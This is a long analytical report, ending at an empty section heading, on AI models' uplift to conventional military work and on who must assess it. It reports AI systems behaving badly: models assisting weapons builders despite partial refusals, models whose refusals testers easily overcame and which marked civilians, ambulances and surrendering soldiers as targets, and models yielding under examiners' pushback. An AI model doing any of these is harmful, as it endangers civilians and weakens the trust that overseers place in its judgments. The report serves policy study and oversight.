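# Who is responsible for assessing the conventional military uplift that AI models give to states?

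## What is conventional military uplift, and what would it mean for no one to be responsible for it?

Conventional military uplift is how much better people can find targets, plan operations, analyse intelligence or design weapons with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than with the best means they would otherwise have. The term excludes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The models are general-purpose ones, such as Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT, from its rival OpenAI. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers.

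Armed forces already use these models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US defence department and other security agencies use Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis and simulation. Days later, Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets during strikes on Iran. Somebody presumably judged the model useful, but that doesn't show whether anybody was required to measure how much it added and act on the result.

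### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the same people could do without the model. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result, as an invented example shows. Twenty junior intelligence analysts get the same 50 photographs and one day to name the place shown in each. Ten of them use maps and a search engine, and they place an average of 10 photographs correctly. The other ten also have an AI model, and they average 25. The uplift is 15 photographs, or a ratio of 2.5. If analysts could already place 20 with a free open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the same new model would add only 5 photographs, a ratio of 1.25. Veterans who place 40 without AI help and 42 with it have a ratio of only 1.05, but they may finish in two hours instead of eight.

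For an army short of analysts, the saved hours are worth more than the two extra photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) draws much the same distinction. Models give low-resource groups expertise they never had, and they increase what states can do when those states are limited by how many analysts or engineers they can employ. Both may still run short of materials. The paper tests models working alone, and Anthropic states that these tests do not measure uplift directly. In the invented example, a model that placed 25 photographs by itself would have shown a capability, but its uplift would be unknown until someone had also tested the analysts.

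The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group gets the model and a comparable group does not. CBRN research has produced only a few such trials, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates. One found an uplift ratio of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4. Another, with 57 novices, found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. A laboratory study found no evidence of uplift, but its eight participants were too few to support a strong conclusion. The paper's own trial had 527 teams playing the attacker and found that overall uplift was below the paper's threshold for concern.

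Leading organisations use the word "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has mostly used the word for differences between one model version and the next. The British usage would exclude a trial with a government's own soldiers doing their lawful job. RAND's broader sense fits the military case because it leaves open whether the gain is welcome.

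Developers also disagree about the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, whereas Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. If the baseline is updated as tools improve, each new model seems to add little, even while what people can do with all of them keeps growing. A fixed year avoids this problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that if existing models are the baseline, total risk could grow very fast without any single release looking dangerous. Comparing a model with today's tools still shows whether providing that particular model changes anything, while comparing with a fixed year shows how far models together have changed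 what an army can do.

### What counts as conventional

Conventional weapons are easier to define by what they are not, according to the United Nations' *Conventional arms and the arms trade*. They work mainly through explosives, kinetic energy or fire, and range from rifles and landmines to tanks, combat aircraft and warships. In 1948, a UN commission set the boundary by defining weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The wording appears in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a yearbook chapter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Because the definition covers future weapons by their effect, a new kind of weapon could in principle count as a weapon of mass destruction even if it were not atomic, radioactive, chemical or biological.

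Conventional military uplift includes help with more than weapons. Soldiers describe an attack as a "kill chain" that begins with finding a target and ends with assessing the damage, and most of the chain is information work. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers focused on hypothetical CBRN weapons and so neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies were already using AI and where errors kill civilians. One can accept this diagnosis without accepting their drastic remedy, which is to exclude personal data from the training of commercial models and perhaps to keep military systems entirely separate from such models.

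For the purposes of responsibility, the two classes differ most in who may lawfully want the help. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to want a better nerve agent, so a developer that finds large uplift there knows roughly what to do with the finding. States have banned a few types of conventional arms outright (UNODA's *Conventional arms* gives anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions as examples), but most states own artillery and aircraft and may use them within the laws of war. A model that makes artillery more accurate could spare civilians, help repel an invasion or help carry one out, so a developer can't tell from the size of the uplift alone whether it is harmful.

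Cyberattack is a borderline case of conventional military uplift. Armies use it alongside bombs and shells, but it rarely works through explosives or fire, and the rules treat it separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold for it, which is material uplift that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Governments have regulated related technology for decades. Khlaaf and colleagues recount that the United States kept tight export controls on encryption until it relaxed them after a long dispute in the 1990s. Because developers and states already watch this field, cyberattack needs to be treated separately from targeting, planning and weapon design.

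### Two sets of rules

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, by which the company means harms as severe as the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic says the policy is not comprehensive and leaves other concerns to its usage rules. Safety frameworks are usually written with an amateur user in mind. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members all agreed only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, although some companies, including Anthropic, had also set thresholds for experts or state weapons programmes.

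State controls, by contrast, start with the recipient. Export controls are laws that require permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries, users or uses. The United States has one set of regulations for arms and another for dual-use items, which have both civil and military applications. The dual-use rules can cover some foreign products with 25 percent or more controlled American content, as Khlaaf and colleagues note. They also apply to certain chips for training AI. Governments created export controls mainly to keep technology from adversaries, but also to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilising stocks of conventional arms. The Arms Trade Treaty has a wider purpose. According to *Conventional weapons*, a page from UNRCPD, a UN disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, the treaty is meant to stop shipments to conflict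 zones where they would probably worsen violence and repression. Weapons that a state means to use itself are subject to a further legal check, the weapons review, which covers compliance with international law.

### Assessing, acting and taking the blame

People who say that "no one is responsible" for military AI may mean that no one has a duty to assess it, that no one has a duty to act, or that no one is to blame. A duty to assess is an obligation to find out how much a model adds to military capability. A duty to act is an obligation to restrict, set conditions on or stop a transfer or use, based on an assessment. Blame is what a court, a parliament or the public assigns after something has gone wrong.

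These can occur separately in practice. A licensing officer who must refuse every sale to an embargoed country has a duty to act but does not need to measure anything. A laboratory contracted to test a model but given no power over its release has only a duty to assess. A commander may face trial for an unlawful strike even if nobody was obliged to study the software that suggested the target. Anthropic tested its models on targeting and drone software, and it introduced filters against weapons development after finding misuse. Such assessment and action are evidence of a duty only if some rule required them, because a company can stop work it does voluntarily.

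For conventional uplift, a responsibility gap exists when no institution has a duty to assess the uplift or a duty to act. Philosophers have used the phrase for cases in which no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the principle that people answer only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine controls it by following the manual, and the manufacturer answers for defects, but neither has enough control over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is a Mars rover that teaches itself to judge terrain and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer could not have foreseen what the rover would learn. Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs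 soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whether to try the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. He found none of these options satisfactory, and because he held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

Both arguments depend on a machine that acts unpredictably. The question of who is responsible for assessing conventional uplift arises even when the software is perfectly predictable and a person makes every decision. Much of the military use of general-purpose models is in decision-support systems, which help people find, rank or check targets or plan operations while a person formally decides. Sparrow allowed that human approval of each attack would avoid his dilemma for some time. But that approval would not show how many more attacks the software lets the approving officer order in a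 day, or require anyone to find out.

The closer precedent is the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described in government. Many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The same problem arises when a model is supplied to an army. A developer trains the model, a contractor builds a targeting tool around it, a ministry buys the tool and an officer uses it, and each can claim that the next is responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) later argued against a common excuse in such chains, "If I don't do it, someone else will." If the excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and no one is responsible. Measuring a model's uplift only against competing models has a similar flaw. If three companies have equally good models and each compares its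 own with the other two, each can truthfully report no uplift, even though an army that buys from any of them becomes much stronger.

Thompson proposed naming particular people in advance to oversee how an organisation works, and making sure that they are both independent and well informed, though each quality tends to make the other harder to achieve. This proposal fits a distinction that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* between passive responsibility, which concerns answering for what has happened, and active responsibility, which concerns what people must promote or prevent. The duties to assess and to act are active responsibilities. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry mostly that engineers and users may be unaware of their obligations or too weak to meet them, but with conventional uplift the obligation may not exist at all.

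### Four recipients and the claim

Which rules apply depends heavily on who receives the help, and there are four kinds of recipient. One is the developer's own state, as when American forces use Claude. Another is an ally or a "third state", meaning a country that is neither a partner nor an enemy. Another is an adversary state, which may buy, steal or download a model, or have its own companies train one. The last is an armed group, meaning an organised force that belongs to no state, which will usually depend on public products and open-weight models. These labels depend on the developer's country and can change over time. The Chinese army is an adversary to an American developer but the home customer of a Chinese one, and a country that is a third state today may be at war with an ally next year.

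This report tests the claim that no institution has to find out how much AI models help with conventional warfare, or do anything about it, when the help goes to a state's own forces, its allies or third countries. On this view, such help falls between safety frameworks, which concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control over AI, and state controls, which concentrate on keeping technology from adversaries.

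The claim that no one is responsible could be false. A framework or an AI law may be worded broadly enough to cover conventional weapons, an export licence may depend on a real study of what the buyer will gain, or a weapons review may force a ministry to examine the model closely. A single binding rule like these would make someone responsible in the cases it covers, so the claim may be true for some recipients and not others. The claim could also be true but harmless. Governments arm their own forces to make them more effective, and they answer for it to parliaments and courts. A private company's judgment about how much stronger its country's army should become might be worth little, and many citizens would not want the company to make that judgment.

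## How much do current models help with conventional military work?

The larger the conventional uplift, the more it matters if nobody has to assess it. The public evidence is recent and mostly indirect. Testers have scored models working alone, Anthropic has described weapons makers it caught using Claude, and the US military has released figures on the speed of its AI systems. Hardly anyone has compared people who have a model with similar people who do not.

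### Designing weapons

A large part of making a weapon accurate is writing software, which language models do well. In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether that skill carries over to munitions. It asked each of five models to write flight code for a simulated small drone that had to hit a vehicle on a road. Four were Anthropic's own (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and two from its more capable Mythos class), and the fifth was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In each trial, a model had 12 launches to improve its code and received flight data and camera pictures after every launch. Each model completed five trials in each of nine settings, which ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys, for a total of 60 launches per setting and 540 per model.

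Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80 percent of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47 percent. With roadside clutter and a varying speed, its rate fell to 30 percent. When the vehicle was a drab colour that blended into the scene, Opus 5 hit it on 8 percent of launches, and no other model hit it. None of the five models consistently solved the hardest settings, so Opus 5 hit its target on only 20 percent of all 540 launches. That total depends on Anthropic's mix of settings as well as the model's ability, and a few more easy settings would have raised it.

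In another test, the drone had to find a target and drop three payloads on it. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if the median miss was five metres or less, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits, bright parked car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| Drone hits, car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
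| Drone hits, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Payload within 5 m, still target | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Payload within 5 m, target moving at about 3 m/s | 76% | 77% | 69% | under half | 53% |

The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is very wide for hitting a car and fairly narrow for dropping a payload on a stationary target. When the car weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and Kimi K3 on almost none. In a navigation test, Kimi K3 flew competently until Anthropic interfered with the satellite signal, and then it ended more than 100 metres from its destination. Opus 5 finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when the signal only dropped out, but no model coped with the most aggressive interference. A free model can therefore already provide useful help with the simpler tasks.

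Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The 60 launches in each setting came from only five attempts at writing the code, so one attempt that started badly could lower a dozen results. Mythos Preview's lead over Mythos 5 on the parked car may be partly luck. The drone hit rates also include early launches, when a model was still finding its mistakes, so they may understate how well the finished code worked.

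It is hard to say whether these scores are too high or too low as a guide to real weapons. The simulated scenery was simpler than a real landscape, but the simulated camera was worse than many that drones carry in war. Nobody built or flew any hardware. But the models had no internet access, no ready-made code to adapt and no human partner, so Anthropic regards the scores as a floor.

Anthropic acknowledges that a lower bound on what models can do does not measure uplift. It reports no scores for human engineers on the drone tasks. A good engineer might have hit the parked car every time, in which case a model would save time for an army that employs such engineers but give it no new ability. Some armed forces also use drones with a dedicated module that tracks the target, which leaves less for a model to add. A group with drones but no engineers could gain far more from the same code.

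Several real weapons makers have tried to get this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on the same day as the tests, describes six conventional-weapons cases that the company's investigators found: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude to help them work out why.

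Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni cell fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

In Russia, a small team of freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The team said it had funding from the Russian defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state body. In China, a user with apparent links to a defence manufacturer used Claude to draft a fire-control specification for an anti-torpedo weapon, parts of its software and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude mostly saved the user time on documents, and Anthropic does not report a finished weapon.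 A second Russian case involved buying goods with both civilian and military uses, and another Chinese user compiled intelligence on foreign microwave weapons.

In the same document, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, and says it looks at speed, scale and depth. It describes the weapons cases but doesn't measure uplift in them. That would be hard to do, because investigators mostly see what a user typed and rarely what happened in the workshop. The weapons developers already had expertise and hardware. They kept using Claude even when it refused them, which suggests that they found it useful, but they might have done the same if it saved them only a few days' work.

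Anthropic chose these six cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such use is. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and none of the Mythos class. All six broke Anthropic's rules, because the report covers only misuse. It would not include an army that uses Claude under contract, however much Claude helped it.

### Finding people and targets

A military has to find a target before it can strike it. Anthropic gave models 6,000 photographs from Flickr and asked where each was taken, without letting the models search the web. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37.0 kilometres, so half its guesses were closer than that. The median error was 47.2 kilometres for Mythos 5, 181 for Opus 5, 384 for Sonnet 5 and 385 for Kimi K3.

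Anthropic had no human scores for these photographs, so it used scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of a street scene. Across 458 matches, the median error was 151 kilometres for players in the top 0.01 percent and 1,714 kilometres for those in the much lower Gold Division. Both Mythos models beat the best players on this measure, and Anthropic describes the leading models as approaching superhuman ability at placing outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose, because the players could look around and move along the street, while the models saw one still picture. The players' scenes also all came from roads, whereas the Flickr pictures varied far more and may have included more landmarks. Neither the players nor the models had maps, search engines or other pictures from the same account, all of which an intelligence analyst would use.

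Median error can also be a misleading measure of military value. Kimi K3's median error was about twice that of Opus 5, yet it placed nearly as many photographs within one kilometre (16.7 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for Opus 5). Mythos Preview placed 23.7 percent within that distance. A location known only to within 37 kilometres is too imprecise for aiming a weapon, but it gives an analyst an area to search in satellite pictures.

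The models performed more similarly when they worked from text. Anthropic gave them posts that 1,697 Twitter users had written in one week of 2010 and asked where each user lived. Median errors ranged from 20.1 kilometres for Mythos Preview to 31.3 for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26.4. At least one model reliably came within a kilometre for 135 users, or 8 percent. Most of these users had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a campus building, and Anthropic attributed 23 of the successes mainly to luck.

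Another test came closer to measuring how much labour a model saves. Models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, then sort those people by how much they would interest an intelligence agency. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview delivered its assessment in about 11 minutes. But Anthropic only estimated the human reading time, and it did not compare the model's assessment with an analyst's. It also invented the accounts, which belonged to fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The task resembles political surveillance more than war, and Anthropic leaves the task of quickly locating forces on a battlefield to future research.

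Two of the misuse cases came closer to military targeting. According to Anthropic, an Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks for tracking US naval forces from public information. They included a list of American personnel taken from photograph captions and a list of websites that revealed ship movements. A Chinese user with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences built a suite of about 16 programs that ranked an opponent's radars and air defences by value and vulnerability. The user made 12 versions of the suite and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Both users produced working material, but Anthropic does not describe any attack that relied on it.

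Even a capable model is of little use for targeting if it refuses the work. Vals AI, an independent testing company, examined this in November 2026. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers three exercises:

- In the first, models marked targets in drone pictures, mostly from a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine.
- Models in the second reported whether people were visible below an observer drone. Simulated strikes followed positive reports, and the models then saw the results.
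- The third used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school that US forces later struck stands beside a military complex.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers. Vals AI describes refusals as uncommon, and those that occurred were easy to overcome. No developer's filter blocked a request. Most models continued with a drone survey after seeing casualties.

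"Uncommon" hides large differences between models, though. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about half of the models identified targets immediately when asked. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that in the drone pictures, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target 71 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are not exactly compliance rates, because a model that marks nothing may have refused or may have seen nothing worth marking.

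Vals AI did not measure how accurate the targeting was, whether it complied with the law of armed conflict or how the models would do in real American military work. It also did not ask the models to decide on a strike. Some results still raise doubts about accuracy. In the drone pictures, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. EconoTimes also reports that Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 69 percent of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never marked it when given the plain request. Weeding out such errors might take an army more time than the model saves, so the same output could be more useful to a force that does not care whom it hits.

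Vals AI also judged that general-purpose models were still impractical for live targeting, because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can carry. In the near term, these models may instead help prepare data for smaller, dedicated targeting systems.

### Planning operations

Planning is harder to score because two good officers can reasonably disagree about a plan. One way around this is to use an examination the military already trusts. Students at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, complete their core courses with an oral examination on strategy. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes MilBench, a pilot in which faculty gave the same examination to four commercial models in February and March 2026. Eight examiners in three panels spoke aloud with the models. They chose two or three questions from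 the official list of 12, asked unscripted follow-ups, and graded each model on its use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, equivalent to an A. ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 both averaged 3.38 and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28, all equivalent to a B-plus. Every model passed on its combined grades, although ChatGPT received a B-minus, which is unsatisfactory under the college's rubric, in at least one category. Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating students.

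Boyce and colleagues found that Claude's lead over the other three was statistically significant, with a probability below 0.1 percent that chance alone would produce such differences. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats nearly 60 category grades as independent when they came from only eight people, each of whom graded the same conversation several times. The examiners also knew that they were talking to machines. One gave grades in the A range and then, in a survey afterwards, predicted grades from below average to failing. Boyce and colleagues suggest having examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future.

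The conversations revealed weaknesses that were only partly reflected in the grades. The models tended to give way when an examiner challenged them, and their answers got worse as a session went on. Gemini misnamed the US forces' joint operating concept, and ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models were not ready for roles in which leaders depend on them in high-stakes situations. Developers have since replaced all these versions or released stronger models, and the college has published its protocol so that others can repeat the test. A repeat would still measure what a model knows about strategy. A colonel who has passed the same examination may gain little from a model at the same level, except when there is too much to read.

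*Mil-SCORE*, a planning benchmark from early 2026, seems to point the other way. Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 100 questions about a single training scenario, with some 50 maps and a set of military orders. Two of the researchers work at the US Army's research laboratory. The easiest questions need one fact from one source, and the hardest require a model to combine maps, data and orders. On a sample of 60 questions, GPT-4o answered 35 correctly (58 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest Claude model in the group, answered 13.

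This odd ranking comes from the test's rules. To save money, Palnitkar and colleagues allowed each model ten steps per question, such as opening a document or looking at a map. Sonnet 4.5 often used its steps to describe what it was about to do and ran out before it had answered, so it scored zero out of 20 on the hardest questions. GPT-4o went straight to the files. It did better on the hardest questions (75 percent) than on the easiest (40 percent) because it was more likely to look things up when a question was obviously difficult. Palnitkar and colleagues concluded that current systems struggle with realistic planning. That conclusion is out of date for the models of late 2026, since all four tested models are old and their scores mostly show how well they worked within a tight step limit. The benchmark would be informative if someone reran it with newer models and no limit, alongside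 officers who answered the same questions with and without a model's help.

The US Air Force has come closest to that in a series of experiments called DASH, which compare AI software with human staff on the same planning problems. In the second experiment, in 2025, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In the Air Force's own account, Henley (2025) wrote that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams.

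Validity had improved by the third experiment. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted these results with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software had made subtle errors.

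These numbers are striking, but they compare the best machine with typical human staff, and they come from the team that runs the programme. Their weight also depends on how many plans each percentage is based on, and on whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written. Most importantly, DASH compared machines with people, but an officer who receives ten plans in eight seconds still has to read them and pick one, which may take longer than 16 minutes. An army also couldn't infer from a good score for specialised planning software how much it would gain from Claude or GPT.

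### What Maven does in the field

The best-known military AI system in use is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon decision-support platform whose main software contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform collects drone video, satellite images, radar data and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. Maven then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

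Language models came later, as an additional layer. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary words, and they can look for patterns across thousands of detections, summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Claude had supplied these functions up to the time CSIS wrote. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Taken literally, that would make the whole process 50 times faster, but the estimate would need a published method before anyone could rely on it.

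Much of Maven's benefit may come from putting data and tools in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). An army could get part of that gain from good databases and a shared map, without a frontier model.

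Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports over 100,000 in September 2026. Some of those users have little choice, because the Pentagon has adopted the system as a permanent programme and shut down alternatives.

The most quoted figures come from the war with Iran. In its first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. The first-day figure also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready, and planners may have prepared much of the target list in advance. Nobody can attribute a particular share of the 1,000 targets to Claude without knowing how fast the same forces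 could have struck them with the language model switched off.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, is the origin of the claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. In a passage that CSIS quotes, the study reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

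The numbers are right, but one comes from an exercise and the other from a war. They also span two decades in which computers, communications and sensors all improved, and AI was only one of the changes. The exercises took place mostly or entirely before Claude could have contributed, since Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The comparison is good evidence that a modern targeting cell needs far fewer people, but it doesn't show how much of the 1,980-person reduction is due to a general-purpose model.

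### Why more targets need not mean more effect

Suppose that a headquarters has ten officers who check proposed targets, each for eight hours a day. If software proposes 100 targets a day, the officers can spend 48 minutes on each. If it proposes 1,000, they have less than five. If 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, the number of errors they need to catch also rises from 5 to 50 a day. If the air force can make only 200 strikes a day, the other 800 proposals only give it more targets to choose from. That may still be valuable, for instance when a mobile missile launcher will be gone in ten minutes. But the extra strikes usually go to less important targets, because a sensible commander hits the most important ones first. The enemy also adapts by moving, hiding and repairing damage.

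The Iran war shows how far the two measures can diverge. Nine months after those first 1,000 strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders were using targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war may have gone badly for reasons unrelated to AI, and might have gone worse without it, but commanders could not have judged from strike counts alone whether they were winning.

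Claims about accuracy have a similar problem. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but the early system's record in Somalia is less reassuring. When the Pentagon first sent Maven's image-recognition software there, special forces found it useless and disconnected it, according to the national security publication Lawfare. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the software arrived and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The rise could have had other causes, such as a change in the rules for strikes, and today's system is much better. Still, Somalia shows that an army can use such software without first establishing that it helps.

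A proper with-and-without study would randomly assign many comparable staff teams to different tools. One group might use Maven without a language model, another Maven with a frontier model, and a third Maven with the best free open-weight model. The difference between the first two groups would be the frontier model's uplift for an army that already has good software. The difference between the second and third would show how much an army would lose if the developer withdrew its model. All the teams would need time to learn their tools, since people often do worse with a new system at first.

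The teams would then work through the same scenarios against an opponent who reacts. Researchers would count the valid targets each team found, the targets it missed and the civilian sites it wrongly proposed. They would also measure how long each team took and how much fighting power the opponent had left. Judges should not know which team used which tool. If the teams with the model proposed three times as many targets but left the opponent as strong as the other teams did, the model would have increased activity with little military benefit.

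Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose that 48 percent of plans by unaided staff are viable, as in the third DASH experiment, and that a model raises this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 270 independent plans in each group. Detecting a rise to 97 percent would take only about a dozen per group. Plans by the same team tend to be similar, so ten teams writing 27 plans each would not be enough to detect the smaller improvement.

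The results would apply only to the kind of army that took part. American staff with 179 data sources and years of practice on Maven might gain little from a newer model. An ally with a tenth as many analysts could gain a lot from the same model, or nothing if its data were still on paper.

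## What do developers' safety frameworks oblige them to assess?

No leading developer has promised in its safety framework to run a study like that, or to assess conventional uplift in any other way. Anthropic comes closest, because its Responsible Scaling Policy names weapons development as a field that AI might one day automate. OpenAI's frameworks contain no threshold (a level of capability at which the developer plans stronger safeguards) for conventional weapons, and neither do those that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025.

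### Weapons development in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the people who rely on them. The fourth applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

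For now, though, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It argues that AI research suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields, and that faster AI research could by itself bring about all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it crossed if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

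Suppose a future model could do the work of 500 missile engineers but could not replace Anthropic's own researchers. It would fit the threshold's general description, but Anthropic's test would not count the threshold as crossed. The test could give early warning about every other field only if AI research were always transformed first. The weapons makers in Anthropic's misuse report didn't need a model that could replace a research laboratory, and the cell in Yemen got useful work on rockets out of ordinary Claude models.

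Even testing models on weapons research would leave out most of what armies now do with them, because finding targets, analysing intelligence and planning operations are not research. A model can transform the work of a 20-person targeting cell while being far from able to replace a large team of top scientists.

Anthropic could assess conventional military uplift without changing its policy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover the threats behind the policy's four thresholds but can also cover others. In the report, Anthropic has to explain how it chose the threats it assesses, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. A contract with a defence ministry might well count as major, but the policy has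 no threshold for conventional military uplift that the officer could check it against.

The sabotage threshold could also cover models used by military customers, because Anthropic expects that it may come to apply to AI systems deployed within governments. Anthropic would then study whether a model might sabotage the military using it, but would still have no obligation to study how much the model strengthened that military.

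### What became of the threshold for state programmes

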